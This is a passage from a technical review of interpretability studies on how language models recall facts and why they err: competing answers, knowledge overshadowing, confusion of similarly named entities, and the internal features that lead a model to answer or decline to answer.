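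If associated errors produce internal states similar to those of correct recall, tools that detect errors from those states should miss them. Cheang and colleagues tested several such tools, along with two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject. They measured each one's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer, where random guessing would get 0.5. For Llama, the AUROCs were 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones.

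They also fine-tuned the models to refuse questions they would get wrong. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. After training on 1,000 associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors. The model trained on unassociated errors refused 28% of questions that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of questions it used to answer correctly. It seems to have learned to refuse when it recalls little about the subject.

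The best detector scored 0.69 on associated errors, clearly above chance. It used the state at the last token, so that state contains some information that distinguishes these errors from correct answers, and the processes that produce the two can't be identical.

### What the labels build in

The classes depend on how much the answer changes when the subject is blocked, so associated errors were bound to show a strong flow of attention from the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and offer the experiments on the states of the subject and the last token as independent support.

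The evidence from corrupting the subject's states is not fully independent of the evidence from cutting off attention, because the two experiments interrupt the same route at different points. Information about the subject can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. If cutting off attention changes the answer a lot, we would expect corrupting the information it carries to change the answer a lot too.

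The labels probably also sort errors by confidence. When a model has no information about someone's father, it may spread its probability over dozens of common first names, and blocking the subject may shift that distribution only slightly. A large shift usually requires a confident answer before blocking. This could explain why the probability of the answer picks out unassociated errors (0.86) but not associated ones (0.49).

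The threshold is also a problem because Cheang and colleagues apply it only to errors and don't report how many correct answers fall below it. If the shifts for correct answers were symmetrical around their average, half of them would fall below the threshold. Half of the errors that came from the same process would then fall below it too, and would be counted as unassociated. Llama would then have about 2,800 associated errors, or 32% of all its errors instead of 16%. The true distribution may be quite different, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often recall machinery produces errors.

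A large shift also doesn't prove that the model recalled anything about the person, because a guess based on the sound of a name depends on the subject too. But the model could make such guesses from obscure people's names too, and associated errors were very rare for them. I find the link with popularity the most convincing part of the study for this reason, and because page views are measured independently of the model.

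The study makes it plausible that a model can draw on what it has learned about a subject in the usual way and still give a wrong answer. It doesn't show how the model comes to give that answer instead of the right one, because none of the measurements track the right one.

### How a competing answer gets ahead

The additive account of recall, in which several components each add to the logits of many answers, suggests how this could happen. Here are some invented contributions for two questions about Obama:

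| | Taught law in: Chicago | Taught law in: Honolulu | Born in: Chicago | Born in: Honolulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked with Obama | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Is a city | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fits this subject and relation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

First, the early layers enrich the subject with everything the model associates with Obama, including both cities. The relation then reaches the final position and raises the logits of cities in general. Lastly, some components raise the logit of the city that fits both the subject and the relation, correctly adding 2 to Chicago for the first question and 2 to Honolulu for the second. But Chicago starts so far ahead that it still has the higher logit on the second question, 8 to 7.

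Every component does the same thing whether the answer is right or wrong. If the link with Chicago contributed 4 instead of 6, Honolulu would score higher, 7 to 6, even though its own support hadn't changed.

In this example, the rival comes from the model's weights. Most of the detailed evidence about model internals concerns rivals in the prompt, which are much easier to study because the experimenter knows what the rival is and can remove it.

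### Rivals in the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts based on facts from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete this prompt by recalling "Apple" or copying "Google". GPT-2 ranked the copied answer higher in 96% of cases and Pythia in about 70%.

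Measured with the logit lens, the logits of both answers rose through the layers of GPT-2. The copied answer's logit began to rise above the other's after the fifth layer, mainly because of attention. Several attention heads attended to the word "Google" and raised its logit.

Two other heads favoured the fact by also attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, not by recalling the fact. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, GPT-2 gave the factual answer in only 0.65% of cases, down from 4.13%. When they multiplied the attention from these heads to the copied word by five, it gave the factual answer in 50% of cases. Three similar changes in Pythia raised the share of factual answers from 30% to 50%. In many cases, suppressing the copied word more strongly was enough to bring back the right answer.

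Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found a serious problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model got right without the redefinition, but GPT-2 did so on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. On the rest, GPT-2 may have answered "Google" partly because its recall of "Apple" was weak even without the redefinition. After filtering the prompts properly, Dotsinski and colleagues still found that boosting the two heads raised GPT-2's share of factual answers from 5% to about 45%.

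They also found several limits:

- More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, and many product names contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". The intervention worked much less well on most other subjects.
- In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.
- When the second sentence was a question instead of a repetition, GPT-2 gave the factual answer about half the time without any intervention. Much of the rival's strength had come from the repeated wording.

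Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on capital cities. (A different Yu wrote the study that sorted errors into enrichment and extraction failures.) A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital. They paired 248 countries with every other country's capital, producing 62,992 prompts.

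The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more likely the model was to give its real capital. This makes sense if the answer depends on the relative strength of two candidates. But the model was also less likely to adopt a false capital that was itself common in the training data, such as Beijing, so appearing more often in the data doesn't always make a false answer a stronger candidate.

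Pythia-1.4b originally gave the real capital in 43% of cases and the false one in 26%. When Yu, Merullo and Pavlick reversed the contribution of a single attention head and scaled it to 70% of its normal size, the model gave the real capital in 4% of cases and the false one in 86.2%. Strengthening the same head raised the share of real capitals only to 50%. The head seemed to promote geographical terms, and the intervention did not carry over to the more varied facts in CounterFact.

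A recent retest suggests that the outcome depends on much more than the strength of the stored fact. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the behavioural experiments on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When they inserted an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement about a capital and the question, the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that matched the statement rose from 29% to 93%. The model's weights were the same in both cases. In some other models, the same paragraph lowered the share.

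Changing the wording of the question could also shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract gives 80). The link with a country's frequency held for 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in the largest Qwen3 model.

As a control, Fouilhé and colleagues also tested whether each model could recall the facts when the prompt contained no false statement. The smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 could not name any of the books' authors, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, it had no stored correct answer to compete with. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the answers, so a false answer usually had to compete with a stored correct one.

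These studies show that a model can have a fact stored in intact weights and still give a different answer because that answer has more support. But a model that answers "Google" after reading "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google" hasn't misremembered the fact. It may even be following the instruction. The copied answer also comes from a different position in the prompt, through heads that specialise in copying, so we can't assume that a wrong answer stored in the weights would override the correct one in the same way.

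### Rivals in the weights

The main evidence on competing stored associations comes from work on knowledge overshadowing, in which a common pattern in the training data displaces a rarer one. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The answer seems to have depended on "AI scientists" and not on "female".

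Formally, suppose a prompt contains two conditions, $A$ and $B$. Condition $A$ overshadows $B$ if the model's prediction is about the same whether or not $B$ is there:

$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether imbalance in the training data causes this by fine-tuning five models on invented facts, such as the future dates of made-up events. Within each group of similar statements, one answer was 10 to 100 times as common as another. The training data contained no contradictions, so a model that learned everything would make no errors.

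The relative rate is how often a model gives the common answer to questions that call for the rare one, divided by how often it gives the common answer when that is right. For example, if a model gives the common answer to 90% of the questions where it is right and 45% of the questions that call for the rare one, the relative rate is 50%. For questions about dates, Llama-2-7B's relative rate rose from 45.7% at a ratio of 10 to 1 to 70.5% at 100 to 1, and Pythia-410m's rose from 16.5% to 26.3%.

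In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens and fitted a simple law to the results:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c}$$

$R$ is the relative rate, $P$ is the frequency of the dominant pattern relative to the rarer one, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. The law has the same form for model size and for the relative length of the text that the common and rare statements share. In "a famous singer in North Korea", for instance, only the word "singer" rules out Kim Jong Un. The fitted laws predicted the rates in fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%.

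The law can only hold over a limited range, since Llama-2-7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1 in the 2024 experiments with random sequences. The effect of size is also less regular than the law suggests. The average rate there was between 77% and 79% for Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and 82% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

A larger problem is that the relative rate doesn't take the right answer into account. A model could have a high rate because it learned the rare fact but the common one outscored it, or because it never learned the rare fact at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues favour the first explanation, competition, but acknowledge that they have not yet examined the models' internal representations. Huang and colleagues similarly note that the field in general relies mainly on observing models' outputs.

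The best evidence for competition comes from the repair that Zhang, Li and colleagues propose in the 2025 paper. Their method, called CoDA, compares the model's predictions for the full prompt $X$ with its predictions for a version $X'$ that hides the overshadowed word. For most candidate answers, the new score is

$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

When asked "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?", a Qwen model answered "Yoshua Bengio". In an example with invented numbers, Bengio has a probability of 0.5 with the word "African" and 0.6 without it, while Timnit Gebru, who was born in Ethiopia, has 0.1 with it and 0.01 without it. Bengio's score is then −0.18 and Gebru's is 2.3, so Gebru ranks higher.

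On a test with random sequences, CoDA raised the share of exactly correct answers from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama-2-7b-chat and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral-7B. On questions about the dates of events, it raised Llama's share from 41.4% to 65.0%. CoDA requires no training and adds no facts, so when it corrected an answer, the right answer must already have had some support that depended on the overshadowed word.

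This is the closest any of these studies comes to removing a stored rival's support, but it isn't a clean test. The subtraction lowers the score of any answer that was likely without the hidden word, so it favours any answer that depends on that word, whether or not a rival caused the original error. It also works on the final probabilities, so it can't show where in the network the rival gained its lead. After the repair, about half of the answers in the random-sequence test were still wrong.

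### Is this just an extraction failure?

One could object that when a model outputs a competing answer, extraction has failed, because the model had the right answer and didn't give it.

If "extraction failure" means any case in which a model doesn't output a fact it has stored, then every such error is an extraction failure by definition. The term then only describes the error and gives us no reason to look for a fault in the late attention heads. As a causal claim, it has to mean that something in extraction worked less well than it does when the model answers correctly. This can be tested because it leads to different predictions.

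The earlier margin example showed that a weakened right answer and a strengthened rival can produce the same error. Adding a third city to the Obama example shows how to tell them apart:

| Born in: | Honolulu | Chicago | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Strong rival | 7 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Failed extraction | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The first difference is in the support for the right answer, Honolulu, which has its normal 7 when the rival is strong but only 5 when extraction fails.

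The two errors also respond differently if we reduce only Chicago's support. If the error comes from a strong rival, lowering Chicago from 8 to its normal 6 corrects the answer. If it comes from failed extraction, Chicago has no extra support to remove, and New York wins if we eliminate Chicago altogether.

To use the first prediction, we need a baseline for normal support, which could reasonably be measured on similar questions about equally well-known people that the model answers correctly. Ortu and colleagues compared the fact's logit with the rival's, which shows that the rival's was higher, but not whether the fact's was lower than it would have been without the rival.

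The second prediction has some support when the rival is in the prompt, since suppressing the copied answer often restored the factual one. But in the question format that Dotsinski and colleagues tested, the same intervention cut the number of copied answers from 2,171 to 175 and raised the number of factual answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. In the remaining 1,403 cases, the model gave a third answer, although it had answered all these questions correctly when the prompt contained no rival. Either the false statement had also weakened the model's recall of the fact, or multiplying the attention by five had side effects.

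Both mechanisms can also contribute to the same error. An attention head's weights across positions always add up to 1, so a head that attends more to a rival elsewhere in the prompt has to attend less to other positions, possibly including the subject. Attending less to the subject would weaken support for the right answer. This trade-off matters less for stored rivals like Chicago, because the model can retrieve both cities from the same position, the end of Obama's name.

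## How can a model retrieve a fact about the wrong entity?

A model that answers that Obama was born in Chicago has identified the right person but retrieved the wrong city. A model can also retrieve a fact about the wrong entity. Before it can recall anything about a subject, it has to identify which entity the words in the prompt name. If it identifies the wrong one, the answer will be wrong even if every later step works normally.

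Suppose a model has learned about two people called Voss. Clara Voss was a chemist from Vienna who spent her career in Geneva. Martin Voss, who is much better known, was a violinist from Oslo. The prompt is "Clara Voss was born in".

| Answer | What it is | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Clara's birthplace | Correct recall |
| Geneva | Clara's workplace | A competing answer wins |
| Oslo | Martin's birthplace | Wrong-entity retrieval |

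Oslo is correct for Martin, whereas Geneva is a wrong attribute of Clara herself. A single answer of Oslo doesn't prove that the model retrieved a fact about Martin, because it might have guessed the city from the sound of the surname. If it also describes Clara as a violinist and names Martin's teachers, it is probably retrieving facts about him. The model's internal state could also mix information about the two people. Oslo would then outscore Vienna much as Chicago outscored Honolulu, so the boundary between wrong-entity retrieval and competition isn't sharp.

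There is very little direct evidence that natural errors on single facts arise this way. The experiments below study names the model handles correctly, cause the confusion deliberately, or use questions that require two facts. They show where such a mistake could happen, but not how often it does.

### From name tokens to a person

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes two difficulties in working out what a name refers to. One name can fit several entities, as "Obama" fits both Barack and Michelle, and one entity can have several names. Names that span several tokens are also difficult, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player.

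The most detailed account of how a model combines such tokens is *Fact Finding*, a series of Google DeepMind posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023). They gave Pythia-2.8b prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each preceded by an example about golf. The 1,500 athletes in the study all played baseball, basketball or American football.

In layers 0 and 1, attention heads bring information about the earlier name tokens to the last one, so the state at "Jordan" also contains information about "Michael". For two-token names, the result is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 convert this sum into a representation of the person, from which a linear map can extract the sport. Attention heads in later layers then carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

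Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the final name token with a linear map built from one attention head, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They also removed the text before the name and the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards. The map still gave the right sport for 85% of athletes when they applied it after layer 6, and for up to 94% when they kept more MLP layers. But removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 had a catastrophic effect.

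These results suggest that the later layers read a sport from whatever representation the early layers have built. If that representation described Michael Jordan when the prompt named a different Jordan, we would expect the same heads to output "basketball". Since information only moves forwards through the prompt, words after the name can only help later layers choose among the facts already retrieved for the name.

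A model may take many layers to identify the right person. For the hockey player Mark Messier, Geva and colleagues found that the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 included "Jr", "Sr" and "senior", which would suit almost any man's name. By layer 35 they included "NHL", "Rangers" and "Canucks". These readings come from the logit lens, which may exaggerate the delay.

### Why names that share tokens are hard to separate

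Looking up a person requires a logical AND: the first name must be "Michael" and the surname must be "Jordan". One artificial neuron can do this for one person. If its inputs are 1 when each name is present and 0 otherwise, the output

$$\max(0,\ \text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$$

is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

A model that knows many more people than it has neurons to spare needs each neuron to serve several of them, which causes a problem. Suppose a neuron should respond to two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and does so whenever the scores for the first name and surname add up to more than a threshold $t$. Then

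$$w_{\text{Michael}} + w_{\text{Jordan}} > t \quad \text{and} \quad w_{\text{Tim}} + w_{\text{Duncan}} > t$$

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

$$(w_{\text{Michael}} + w_{\text{Duncan}}) + (w_{\text{Tim}} + w_{\text{Jordan}}) > 2t$$

If a neuron works directly on the sum of the name tokens and responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, at least one of the swapped names, Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, must also exceed its threshold.

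The model could reduce the problem by having many neurons, each serving a different group of athletes, so that their mistakes cancel out. The Google DeepMind team tested a simple version of this idea, in which each neuron reads the name tokens and directly writes all the facts about the person. It failed several tests. In one, the team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons.

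This result makes wrong-entity retrieval more complicated than the Voss example suggests. If different neurons look up different facts, a model could confuse two people's birthplaces and still get their professions right. A consistent set of facts about Martin would be strong evidence that the model had confused him with someone else, but a single fact about him wouldn't rule out that confusion.

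Alternatively, the early MLPs may convert each full name into a representation unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a token, and later MLPs may look up facts from it. To test this, the team compared the average MLP output for two known names with the average for the same names with their surnames swapped. If an MLP treated a name as the sum of its parts, the two averages would be identical. If it completely separated names that share tokens, the swapped names would be no closer to the originals than arbitrary unknown names are. Most layers fell in between, with much but not all of the additive structure gone.

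That remaining structure is a plausible source of confusion. The model might give a little-known Michael Duncan some of Tim Duncan's attributes, especially if it has learned few facts about Michael to outweigh them. But this is an inference from internal states, and we can't tell from the study how often such confusion leads to a wrong answer, because Nanda and colleagues kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

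This selection could also hide cases where the model confuses two people but still gives the right answer. If the model mistook an obscure basketball player called Jordan for Michael Jordan, it would answer "basketball" and the player would stay in the sample. If the obscure Jordan played baseball, the same mistake would produce a wrong answer and remove him. The team acknowledges a similar problem with guesses: if the model picked a sport at random for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, about 333 of the answers would be right. The 50% threshold excludes low-confidence guesses, but it wouldn't exclude a confident answer based on the wrong person.

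### Supplying an identity from inside the model

A more recent study shows directly that later layers can produce facts about an entity that the prompt doesn't name. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across different prompts. They found a candidate for each of 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% of the candidates were in the first six layers.

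Reversing the sign of the Obama neuron and tripling its strength cut a normalised score for recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed checks of this kind.

Yona and colleagues then replaced the name in each question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the state at "X" to an average over many entities and activated the neuron for the original entity. On 109 questions for which the full name had worked, the model's top five predictions included the first token of the right answer 63.3% of the time. The rate was 1.8% both with the average state alone and when they activated a different entity's neuron.

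This resembles an induced form of wrong-entity retrieval, in which the early layers supply an identity and the rest of the model recalls facts that fit it. The success rate is probably inflated, because the researchers chose the activation strength that worked best for each entity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in other model families, and the study covers only well-known entities.

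Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" activated the same neuron as the correct spelling. This helps when a user makes a typo, but it might also lead the model to mistake a little-known person for a famous one with a similar name.

The paper's appendix lists the same top neuron for "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", a possible example of overlap. The method reads activations at the last token of a name, so this neuron may respond only to the city. It passed the checks for Troy but not for Helen, and the overlap doesn't show that Qwen confuses the two. Other pairs of names that share words have separate neurons, including Muhammad and Muhammad Ali, and New York and New York City.

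No method of combining name tokens can separate two people with exactly the same name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether five models could tell apart historical people from the Mongol world. Given only the names, none solved any of the five cases in which different people had identical names. With passages from historical sources, one model solved four of the five and declined to answer the fifth. The test required matching records rather than recalling stored facts, but it shows that the information needed to identify someone may have to come from outside the name.

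### Questions that pass through another entity

Some prompts require an attribute of an entity they don't name. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then retrieve his spouse, Yoko Ono. It could get the final answer wrong by identifying a different performer, or by identifying Lennon but failing to retrieve his spouse.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined natural errors on questions like this in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They selected questions where the model answered each half correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong, which gave between 202 and 595 errors per model. To exclude shortcuts, they also removed questions the model could answer without the song's name or without the word "performer".

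They used a method called Patchscopes to test whether the model had identified Lennon. They took the model's internal state at the end of "Imagine" and inserted it into another prompt, in place of an "x" that followed several short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model continued by naming John Lennon, they counted the state as encoding him.

They also tested a repair called back-patching, which takes a state from a later layer and inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer. The computation then continues from there, which in effect gives the model more layers to finish the task.

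| Model | Intermediate entity found: right answers | Intermediate entity found: wrong answers | Errors corrected: patch at end of first half | Errors corrected: patch at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 66% | 56% |
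| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 63% | 62% |

The right intermediate entity was detectable in 41% to 78% of the errors, so failing to identify the performer can't alone explain many of them. In the remaining errors, the model may have identified someone else. But the method also failed to find the right entity in 25% to 54% of the correct answers, so we can't treat a failure to find Lennon as evidence that the model identified the wrong person.

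Biran and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to timing. The early layers resolve the first half of the question, and the later layers have to answer the second. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in wrong answers, compared with 8.9 in right ones. The delay was smaller in three other models. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the entity appeared slightly earlier in wrong answers than in right ones.

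Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the errors, which fits the timing explanation, but some of these corrections could be luck. An error counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. A useful comparison would be how often the same search produces a particular wrong answer of the same type. Back-patching also preserved all the right answers, but this too required only one successful pair per question, so it doesn't show that any single patch is harmless.

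In 33% to 65% of the errors, Patchscopes also found the right final answer at the end of the prompt. This suggests that the model had sometimes nearly finished the task, or had finished it but then gave another answer. But inserting a state into an early layer lets the model process it further, so the answer may not have been present in the original run. The measurements also track only Lennon and Ono, so they don't show whether the model named another performer's spouse instead.

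### When the prompt supplies the facts

A model can attach a correct attribute to the wrong person, and the clearest demonstration uses facts stated in the prompt. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model has to keep him linked with Thailand.

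Feng and Steinhardt found that the model does this by adding matching labels, which they call binding IDs, to the internal states of each person and that person's country. For entity $e$ and attribute $a$ in pair $k$, they write these states as

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms represent the person or country, and the $b$ terms represent the label. The label depends on which pair it belongs to, but not on who or what is in the pair. When a question names Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

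To test this, they swapped the labels of the two countries in LLaMA-30b without changing anything else. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second. Swapping the labels of the people instead had almost the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the pairs matched again. Random changes of the same size barely reduced accuracy. When only one set was swapped, the model still retrieved a country, but it was the other person's.

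Later work found that these labels are only part of the process. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable for entities in the middle of a long list. The models also use two other mechanisms that give a sharper signal, which the paper calls lexical and reflexive.

These findings may not apply to facts stored in the weights. In the Alice and Bob passage, the model creates the links while reading, so they exist only in its internal states for that prompt. It learned the links between Clara and Vienna and between Martin and Oslo in training, where neither person was "first" or "second". A question about Clara alone also doesn't mention a second person the model has to distinguish from her. But if a user pasted in biographies of both, the model could confuse their labels even if it had never seen either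 name in training.

### How mistaken identity can look like missing knowledge

The top-1% rule of Yu and colleagues would class the Clara Voss error as an enrichment failure, or missing knowledge, because the MLP readings at "Voss" are full of Martin's attributes, including Oslo and violins, and Vienna never ranks near the top.

In this example, the model has stored Clara's birthplace, but enrichment has worked well for the wrong person. A test that tracks only Vienna would give the same result for a model that had never encountered Clara.

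The attention test that Cheang and colleagues used would probably class the same error as associated, and so similar to correct recall, because the answer depends heavily on the name. Both measurements could be accurate, but neither shows whose birthplace Oslo is. The model might also give the wrong answer with high confidence, since internal features that mark an entity as known could respond to Martin.

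To detect mistaken identity, researchers would also have to track the other person's attributes. They could check whether the state at "Voss" favours several facts about Martin more strongly than it does for an unrelated person with an equally unfamiliar name. They could also repeat the question with a description, such as "The chemist Clara Voss was born in". An answer of "Vienna" would make it more likely that the model had the fact all along, although "chemist" might also make Vienna a better guess.

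## What produces a confident answer when nothing was recalled?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. When a user's question contained the same name, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) use these two responses in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to introduce their work on what stops the model from making up an answer.

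The model has presumably learned nothing about Batkin, so neither response involves a failed lookup. The responses differ in whether the model withheld an answer. Fabrication, a specific wrong answer that draws on no stored association with the subject, is in this sense a failure to withhold. The training data may never have contained the missing fact, so the main thing to explain is why the model answered anyway.

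A "confident" answer can be one stated without a hedge or one to which the model gives a high probability. The sentence about pickleball is confident in the first sense, but the model may have given "Pickleball" only a slightly higher probability than several other sports.

### What correct answers leave out

A model can answer or decline whether or not it can recall the fact, which gives four outcomes:

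| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| It can recall the fact | Correct recall, or an error such as a competing answer | Needless refusal |
| It can't recall the fact | Fabrication, or a lucky guess | Appropriate refusal |

The studies of correct recall drew nearly all their cases from the top left. Answering was right in all of those cases, so anything that might have stopped the model from answering was inactive or too weak to matter. A search for components needed for correct answers would therefore have missed it.

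Most of those studies also used models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, which were not trained to decline to answer. Even Yu and colleagues' study of errors took the highest-ranked capitalised token as the answer, so it could not record refusals.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model needs some internal sign of which names it has learned about to withhold an answer about Batkin but not about Michael Jordan. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

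They then used sparse autoencoders to break the state at the last token of each name into features, and scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of entities in a group for which the feature is active. A feature that responds to 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that respond to unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues ranked the features by their lowest score across the four entity types, so a feature that worked only for basketball players would rank low.

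The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The last word of a famous title is easy to guess, but these features probably don't just register how predictable the text is, because their correlation with the token's probability was never above 0.07.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and included Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of songs for which each feature was active:

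| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unfamiliar names | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features respond in the expected direction, but in both Gemma models the unfamiliar-name feature missed almost half of the songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons. Even so, a model that relied on this feature alone to decide when to decline to answer would often fabricate an answer.

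Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are also imperfect. A model can guess two attributes of a song it has never encountered, or fail to recall the attributes they asked about for a song it has encountered.

### Switching refusal on and off

Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether the features affect how the chat versions of these models behave. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to Gemma 2 2B and added the unfamiliar-name feature to the state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The model then declined to answer almost every time, for every type of entity. When they instead altered the weights so that no component could write this feature, refusals fell sharply. Adding the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B not at all.

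These interventions were strong, with an added vector around twice as large as the state it was added to. An intervention that prevents one fabrication can cause another at a slightly higher strength, as the responses to one question show. Without intervention, Gemma 2 2B answered that the player Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin, although it had no correct information about him. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, and at 400 it wrote that it couldn't find any information. At 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player, although the dataset contains only basketball players.

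Lindsey and colleagues propose a mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a confident answer when it has recalled nothing. They trained a replacement model that approximates the original's MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features influenced each response. They then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever the prompt has the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Features for known entities and known answers suppress them, which lets the model answer. The following numbers are invented, but they show how this arrangement could produce three different outcomes:

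| | Michael Jordan's sport | Michael Batkin's sport | Familiar name, no stored fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default support for declining | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Suppression by familiarity | −5 | 0 | −4 |
| Remaining support for declining | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Support for the best answer | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Outcome | Correct answer | Refusal | Fabrication |

The best answer in the last column has no more support than the best guess about Batkin. The model gives it because the familiar name has removed most of the support for declining to answer.

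The interventions mostly fit this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave answers like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline to answer a question about Jordan, although a similar intervention did make Gemma 2 2B decline to answer one about a well-known player. The changes to Haiku's features also had to be very large compared with their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

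The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The study therefore shows that this mechanism can operate in one commercial model. It does not show how many fabrications the mechanism explains, or whether the much larger systems of 2026 work the same way.

### A familiar name without the fact

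The third column of the invented table is based on a real example. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous, but Karpathy didn't write it. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who took part in the study, Haiku declined to answer.

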